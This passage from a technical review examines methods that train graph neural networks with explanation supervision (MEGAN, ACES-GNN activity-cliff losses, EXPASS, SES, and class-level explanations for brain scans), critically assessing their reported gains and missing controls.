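The same study used a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Nobody had marked the responsible atoms, but chemists suspect that a nitro group is a main cause. Teufel and colleagues kept only mutagenic molecules with a nitro group attached to a benzene ring and non-mutagenic molecules without one, so this group determines the label in the remaining set of roughly 3,500 molecules.

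Each training set had just ten molecules. Marking the chemical group known to be linked to mutagenicity raised accuracy by 13 points, while random marks made a non-significant difference of one point. Explanations generated by other models also helped, but less than marking the known group. The molecules are real, but the way they were selected made the task close to a planted-motif test. In the full collection, some mutagenic molecules lack the group and some non-mutagenic ones have it, so marks on the group would explain only part of the labels.

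Neither experiment tested the networks on out-of-distribution data or included a shortcut for the explanations to correct. The blue motif was equally common in both classes, so a network gained nothing by relying on it. The results show that exact explanations can replace missing training examples, but not that they make a network more robust.

### Explanations for a whole class

Sometimes experts know what generally distinguishes two classes but cannot explain individual examples. *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks* (Etemadyrad, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extends GNES to this case. Its graphs come from brain scans, with regions as nodes and connections as edges. Every person in a class has the same target explanation. The tasks were to predict sex, age group and autism.

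The method combines the explanations of many graphs into one explanation per class and compares that with the target. The simplest versions take the average, minimum or maximum of each score. The most elaborate version groups similar explanations into patterns and learns a logical formula for each class, for example that a graph belongs to the class if any of three patterns is present. It then retrains the network with the explanation loss and repeats these steps until the patterns stop changing.

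This version did best, raising accuracy from 73.6% to 75.9% for age group, from 82.9% to 83.8% for sex and from 73.0% to 74.4% for autism. The figures are averages over five runs, but Etemadyrad and colleagues give no spread, so the smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. They also did not try random regions.

The target explanations are also questionable. For age and sex, they come from a study of 95 people aged 19 to 85, but the network had to separate people aged 22 to 29 from those aged 29 to 35. Regions that change over a lifetime may not differ between these two groups. The researchers also had to transfer the regions to another map of the brain by choosing the nearest match. For autism, the explanation was a list of the ten connections that contributed most to classification in an earlier study. If that study used some of the same scans, the list could contain information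 about the people in the test set.

The table compares the sources of the explanations and the effects on prediction. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy, or hundredths of AUC where stated.

| Experiment | Source of the explanations | Effect on prediction | Random explanations tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNES, molecules | Annotators, using general chemical criteria | +0.6 to +3.0 points of AUC, partly without human marks | No |
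| GNES, scene graphs | Annotators | +0.3 and +0.8 points | No |
| MEGAN, predicting a quantity (Teufel and colleagues) | Planted motifs | r-squared +0.03 with one channel, none with two | No |
| MEGAN, 100 synthetic training graphs (Teufel and colleagues) | Planted motifs | +12 points | Yes, no significant effect |
| MEGAN, ten training molecules (Teufel and colleagues) | A known group in selected molecules | +13 points | Yes, no significant effect |
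| Brain scans (Etemadyrad and colleagues) | Earlier brain studies, one explanation per class | +0.9 to +2.3 points | No |

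## Can graph explanations be had without expert annotators?

Explanations for graphs can come from laboratory measurements or from a model, so nobody has to mark individual atoms. Both sources have slightly improved prediction, but most of the experiments lack the controls needed to show that the content of the explanations caused the improvement.

### Explanations from activity cliffs

In an activity cliff, two molecules have nearly the same structure but very different potency against the same biological target, usually a protein. *GraphCliff* (2025) gives an example of two molecules that differ at a single place, where one has a CH₂ group and the other a C=O group. The CH₂ molecule has an inhibition constant of 4.1 nanomolar, and the C=O molecule has one of 127 nanomolar. A lower constant means that it takes less of the compound to block the target, so the C=O molecule is about 31 times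 weaker.

According to *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024), activity cliffs can confuse chemists' understanding of how structure relates to activity, but they can also be useful because they reveal a change that matters when most changes have made little difference. GNNs tend to miss them because altering one atom or bond leaves most of a molecule's local neighbourhoods unchanged. Message passing can therefore give the original and altered molecules nearly the same vector, and the network then predicts nearly the same potency for both.

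A cliff also provides an explanation, because the two molecules are identical except for certain atoms, and those atoms should account for the difference in potency. In the example, the CH₂ group should get a higher attribution than the C=O group. A program can find the largest structure that the two molecules share and treat the remaining atoms as the explanation.

This is less informative than a chemist's marks would be, because it gives the direction of the effect but not each atom's contribution. If the molecules differ in two places, it gives only the combined effect of both differences.

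### The two losses in ACES-GNN

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an explanation loss from these pairs in *ACES-GNN*. They count two molecules as a cliff if their potencies differ at least tenfold and at least one of three similarity measures exceeds 90%. The measures compare the whole molecules, their central scaffolds, or the text strings that represent the molecules.

The guided attribution is a version of Grad-CAM that keeps negative values, so an atom can count against potency. For molecules i and j with potencies yᵢ and yⱼ on a logarithmic scale, let dᵢ be the sum of the attributions of the atoms in i that differ from j, and cᵢ the sum for the atoms they share. The losses are

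ranking loss = max(0, −(dᵢ − dⱼ) × (yᵢ − yⱼ))

shared-atom penalty = cᵢ² + cⱼ²

total loss = squared prediction error + λ × Σ (ranking loss + shared-atom penalty)

where the last sum covers all the cliff partners of molecule i in the training set. A molecule without partners contributes only its prediction error. The ranking loss is zero when the differing atoms have the higher total in the more potent molecule. The shared-atom penalty is there because earlier work had suggested that models predict cliffs badly when they rely too much on the structure the two molecules share.

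For the CH₂ and C=O pair, the potencies differ by 1.49 on this scale. The attributions in the table are invented.

| | CH₂ group | C=O group | Shared atoms, CH₂ molecule | Shared atoms, C=O molecule | Ranking loss | Shared-atom penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| After training | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Before training, the network gives most of its attribution to the shared atoms and some to the wrong group. The two losses add up to 1.43. Chen and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.001 and 0.1, so this pair would add at most 0.14 to the total loss.

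The ranking loss does not depend on the size of the effect. An attribution gap of 0.01 in the right direction satisfies it as well as a gap of 0.6, even though the potencies differ 31-fold. The shared-atom penalty is more questionable, because it discourages the network from using atoms that may well explain why both molecules bind to the target at all, even though they cannot explain why one is stronger. The penalty also squares the sum of the shared atoms' scores, so scores of 0.5 and −0.5 on two shared atoms cancel and add no penalty.

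### What changed on the 30 targets?

The data cover 30 targets and 48,707 molecules, of which 35,632 are distinct. Most targets have fewer than 1,000 molecules, and between 8% and 52% of a target's molecules belong to a cliff. Chen and colleagues trained a separate message-passing network for each target and repeated this with ten divisions of the data. They grouped similar molecules and split every group between training and test data, so the tests are in-distribution.

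The table gives averages over the targets. The direction score is the share of cliff explanations in the test data for which the attributions favour the right molecule, and guessing would score about 0.5. The random forest, an older kind of model, combines many decision trees. Its input is a fingerprint of the molecule, a list of 1,024 entries that records which small groups of atoms are present. Its attributions come from masking atoms.

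| Measure | Network, labels only | Network, with cliff explanations | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction score (higher is better) | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.838 |
| Root-mean-square error, cliff molecules | 0.829 | 0.814 | 0.773 |
| Root-mean-square error, all molecules | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| Mean absolute error, cliff molecules | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.618 |
| Mean absolute error, all molecules | 0.569 | 0.568 | 0.513 |

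The direction score rose on 28 of the 30 targets. In one pair of molecules that act on a dopamine receptor, the ordinary network wrongly rated an NH₂ group above an OH group, while the supervised network rated them in the correct order.

The gain in prediction was much smaller. Root-mean-square error on cliff molecules, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell significantly (p < 0.01), but a typical prediction was still off by a factor of about 6.5, down from about 6.7. Chen and colleagues report no significant improvement in mean absolute error, although a chart in their supplement marks the change for cliff molecules as significant at the 5% level. Root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight, so the supervision probably reduced some of the largest errors and left most of the others about the same.

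The random forest did better on every measure. Supervision closed a little over a third of the network's gap to the random forest in the direction score and about a quarter of the gap in root-mean-square error on cliffs. A chemist who only wants accurate predictions on these targets would therefore gain more by switching to the random forest than by supervising the network. The random forest's attributions are slower to compute, because masking requires a new prediction for every atom.

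Chen and colleagues report in their introduction that both explanations and predictions improved on 18 targets, and in their results that the direction score improved significantly on 18 targets. The tables and charts in the supplement confirm both counts, but only ten targets are in both sets.

Root-mean-square error on cliffs fell on 18 targets, rose on 11 and stayed the same on one. That is also not many more improvements than chance would produce. The overall result is significant because the decreases in error were generally larger than the increases.

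Cliff explanations helped two weaker types of GNN more, cutting their root-mean-square error on cliff molecules from 1.146 to 1.074 and from 1.183 to 1.084. Both still did much worse than the first network did without explanations. Readers cannot check the average for the first of these two GNNs because the supplement lists identical cliff errors with and without supervision on every target, which must be a mistake.

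### Did better explanations cause better predictions?

Across the 30 targets, improvements in the direction score and in root-mean-square error on cliffs had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval about 0.25 to 0.77). An earlier version of *ACES-GNN* called the relationship strong, and the published article calls it positive. Chen and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that correcting a model's explanations can make it generalise better.

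The same correlation could arise even if the explanations had no effect on the predictions. Suppose that in one training run the network happens to learn that a C=O group weakens a compound. It will then predict the potency of compounds with that group better, and its attributions will give the group a lower score because they estimate how the network arrives at its output. Both measures use the cliff molecules in the test data, so a run that does better on one by chance would tend to do better on the other.

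Some other results fit poorly with the simple account that better explanations reliably cause better predictions. Chen and colleagues found that a larger λ almost always improved the explanations but could seriously damage the predictions. If the account were right, we would expect both to improve together over a wider range of λ values. Ferreira and colleagues had found a similar conflict in text classifiers.

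The tests of each loss on its own are also informative. The table again gives averages over the ten divisions of the data.

| Training | Direction score | Root-mean-square error, cliff molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.723 | 0.829 |
| Shared-atom penalty only | 0.726 | 0.841 |
| Ranking loss only | 0.768 | 0.828 |
| Both losses | 0.765 | 0.814 |

The ranking loss alone improved the direction score as much as both losses together, but it barely changed the average error. Erratic runs on two targets probably hide a small reduction in error. When only the random seed varied, each loss on its own reduced the error from 0.827 to 0.816. These results are weak evidence that correct directions lead to better predictions.

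Chen and colleagues did not run a control in which they trained the network the same way but marked randomly chosen atoms or reversed the order of potency within each pair. They also used validation data to choose λ from 12 values for each target. The ordinary network had no such setting to tune, and this extra choice alone might produce a small advantage.

One check did support a real change in the network, because attribution techniques that were not used in the loss also improved. The direction score rose by 0.043 for the guided technique, 0.021 for integrated gradients and 0.019 for input-times-gradient, and all three gains were significant across the targets. A fourth technique, which averages gradients over slightly noisy inputs, gained only 0.009. These results are better than those for guided top-layer attention in text, where most other techniques showed no change. But all four techniques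 rely on gradients of the same network, so masking atoms would have been a more independent test. Chen and colleagues used masking only on the random forest.

#### Is it the atoms or the pairs?

The training data already contains the structures and potencies of both molecules. A cliff explanation adds only the assumption that the network should attribute the difference in potency to the atoms that differ.

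Other methods use activity cliffs without supervising attributions. *Activity Cliff-Informed Contrastive Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* trains the network to represent molecules with vectors that reflect their differences in activity, while it also learns its usual task. *GraphCliff* changes the network's design so that message passing preserves small local differences.

Supervision in ACES-GNN has a similar side effect. In the ordinary network, many test molecules had almost the same vector despite very different potencies. After training with cliff explanations, the vectors of many cliff pairs were further apart. Some of the gain may therefore come from separating the pairs, regardless of which atoms the explanations mark as important. Comparing an explanation loss with a contrastive loss on the same 30 targets would help to settle this.

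Supervision improved predictions less on targets with a larger share of cliff molecules, which is surprising if each cliff supplies a good explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the differing atoms are only a proxy for the true cause, which may take detailed biophysical work to establish. More cliffs would then add noise to the explanations. They also note that very diverse cliffs make the test molecules harder to predict.

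#### The earlier substructure-aware loss

Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, had already trained networks on the atoms that differ between similar molecules. They started from the observation that attributions for GNNs had performed poorly compared with masking atoms in a random forest.

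Their loss takes pairs of training molecules with a common scaffold and trains the network's vectors for the differing atoms to account for the difference in activity. This needs no attribution during training, so it avoids computing the gradient of a gradient. It also uses the size of the difference in activity, which the ranking loss in ACES-GNN uses only to weight pairs in the wrong order.

Amara and colleagues show four pairs as examples. In the two that differed at a single site, the ordinary network's attributions had the wrong direction and the new loss corrected them. Both networks gave similar attributions for the other two, which differed at several sites.

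Chen and colleagues tested a variant inspired by this approach, replacing Grad-CAM in their own losses with a small additional network. The variant did only slightly better than the shared-atom penalty alone. They argue that such a network has no built-in connection to the reasons for the prediction, so training it can leave those reasons unchanged. The variant kept their ranking loss, so the experiment does not directly test the method of Amara and colleagues.

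### EXPASS: removing messages that look unimportant

Activity cliffs exist only where someone has measured the potency of similar molecules. A network's own explanations are available for any graph. Giunchiglia, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training GNNs using Explanation Directed Message Passing*, introduced EXPASS, which uses them to decide which messages to pass on during training. In simplified form, an ordinary layer computes

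new vector of u = update(old vector of u, Σ message from v to u)

where the sum covers the neighbours v of node u. EXPASS changes this to

new vector of u = update(old vector of u, Σ s(u, v) × message from v to u)

where s(u, v) is the importance that an explainer gives to the edge. An edge with a score near zero passes on almost nothing. Training has three steps.

1. The network trains normally for a burn-in period, usually 5 to 15 passes over the data, because explanations of an untrained network would be unreliable.
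2. In each batch, the method picks 40% of the graphs that the network classifies correctly. It freezes the network and runs GNNExplainer on each of them five times, then takes the median score for each edge.
3. It keeps the 30% to 40% of edges with the highest scores and trains the network on the weighted messages.

GNNExplainer needs up to 200 steps per run, so each explained graph can take 1,000 optimisation steps on every pass. The scores are fixed while the network trains, so EXPASS does not have to differentiate through the explainer. But this also means that EXPASS has no explanation loss. The explanation changes the input to each layer instead of serving as a target.

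EXPASS raised AUC by an average of 1.51% and F1 by 1.05% compared with the same networks without explanations, across five types of GNN and four datasets of molecules and proteins. Each result is an average of three runs, and many individual gains are well within the spread between runs. On a protein dataset, for example, the AUC of one common network rose from 0.73 ± 0.05 to 0.74 ± 0.03.

The same network gained more on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, where its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.77. However, the test set has only about 38 molecules, and the standard deviation without EXPASS was 0.11. In a separate test of classifying medical papers in a citation network, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points for four types of GNN and fell by 1.8 points for the fifth.

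The effect of EXPASS also depends on the explainer. With PGMExplainer, which scores nodes instead of edges, EXPASS lowered this network's AUC on the same protein dataset from 0.73 to 0.66.

They also report that the explanations became about 40% more faithful. Their measure compares the output for the whole graph with the output for the highest-scoring part alone. EXPASS trains networks on graphs with most edges removed, so their output should change less when the test reduces the graph in the same way. The improvement may come more from this training than from better explanations.

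#### A comparison with random edges

Giunchiglia and colleagues ran something close to a random-explanation control by comparing EXPASS with DropEdge, an earlier method that removes random edges during training to reduce overfitting. They tested one type of network on one dataset, in which the label depends on whether a molecule contains an unbranched carbon chain and a C=O group. EXPASS did better over a wide range of settings for how many edges to keep, so it mattered which edges the method removed.

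The size of this advantage is uncertain. The article gives an average AUC gain of 9.53% over ordinary message passing, but the ordinary network already had an AUC of 0.97 on that dataset, and AUC cannot exceed 1. The figure is presumably the gain over DropEdge, which removes edges at random. DropEdge is a weak baseline on this task because some settings remove most of the edges, and removing most of a molecule's bonds at random can easily destroy the carbon chain that determines the label.

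In a deep GNN, repeated message passing makes the nodes' vectors more and more alike, which is called oversmoothing. Giunchiglia and colleagues argue mathematically that EXPASS slows this down. Their argument relies on the graph having fewer or weaker edges, so this part of the case for EXPASS does not depend on good explanations and would apply to many other ways of removing edges.

### SES: learned masks as supervision

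*SES* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the network learn its own explanations and then train on them. It classifies single nodes in a large graph, for example by predicting the topic of each paper in a citation network.

In the first phase, a mask generator is trained alongside the GNN. It gives each input feature and each neighbour a weight, and these weights form the masks that serve as explanations. One of the generator's losses requires the GNN to predict the labels from the weighted input.

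In the second phase, SES ranks every node's neighbours by their mask weights and takes the top 80% as positive examples. It draws an equal number of negative examples at random from nodes that are not neighbours. The triplet loss for a node is

triplet loss = max(distance to positives − distance to negatives + 1, 0)

where the distances are between the vectors the network computes. If a paper lies 1.2 from its positives and 1.5 from its negatives, the loss is 0.7. Training therefore moves the paper closer to the positives or further from the negatives. The usual cross-entropy continues alongside this loss.

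The table gives accuracy for SES built on a standard GNN. The best competitor is the most accurate of the seven other methods that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Dataset | Standard GNN (%) | Best competitor (%) | SES without triplet loss (%) | SES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, citations | 86.8 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| CiteSeer, citations | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| PolBlogs, links between political blogs | 93.9 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 97.9 |
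| CS, co-authors in computer science | 90.1 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 94.5 |

SES beat the best competitor by 0.84 to 2.59 points when it used the better of two underlying networks on each dataset. Without the triplet loss, it performed about as well as that competitor, so most of its lead comes from the second phase.

This phase may not need the explanations. The mask removes only the lowest-ranked fifth of a node's neighbours, and papers that cite each other are often about the same topic, so pulling neighbours together should help even with no mask. Huang and colleagues did not try using a random 80% of the neighbours, or all of them, as positive examples. They did stop applying the neighbour mask to the network's input in the second phase, which lowered scores by 0.3 to 1.3 points, but this did not test how SES selects the positive examples.

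Another experiment shows that poor masks can reduce accuracy. When masks from GNNExplainer replaced the learned ones, accuracy on Cora fell to 75.5%, 15 points below SES and 11 below the standard GNN. With masks from another explainer, accuracy was 87.5%. The content of the masks therefore affects the result, but replacing them also removed the first phase's joint training, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

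### What can a model learn from its own explanation?

An explainer computes its scores from the network's parameters, the graph and sometimes the label. Unlike a chemist's marks, these scores contain no outside knowledge about which atoms matter. Even activity cliffs add some, because they use a rule from chemistry.

A self-generated explanation can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose most mutagenic molecules in a training set have both a nitro group and a chlorine atom, and the network has learned to rely on the chlorine. An accurate explainer will highlight the bond to the chlorine. EXPASS would then weaken the messages around the nitro group, which the network would need to correct the mistake.

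Giunchiglia and colleagues try to avoid learning from spurious explanations by using only correctly classified graphs. But a model that relies on a shortcut can still classify the training graphs correctly, so this filter would keep the chlorine explanation. SES has the same problem if its masks learn to favour a misleading feature. Neither method was tested with a planted shortcut, and the main experiments for both used in-distribution test data.

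Self-generated explanations may still help in other ways. Removing low-scoring edges can reduce noise and overfitting, and the triplet loss uses the fact that connected nodes tend to share a label. Both are forms of regularisation, guided to some degree by what the network has already learned. GPT-3 also became more robust when Ludan and colleagues trained it on its own explanations, but it had already learned a great deal of language, whereas the GNNs in these experiments had only their training graphs to learn from.

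A stricter control for EXPASS would shuffle each graph's importance scores among its edges, which would keep the number of removed edges and the strength of the remaining messages the same. For SES, picking the positive neighbours at random would be enough.
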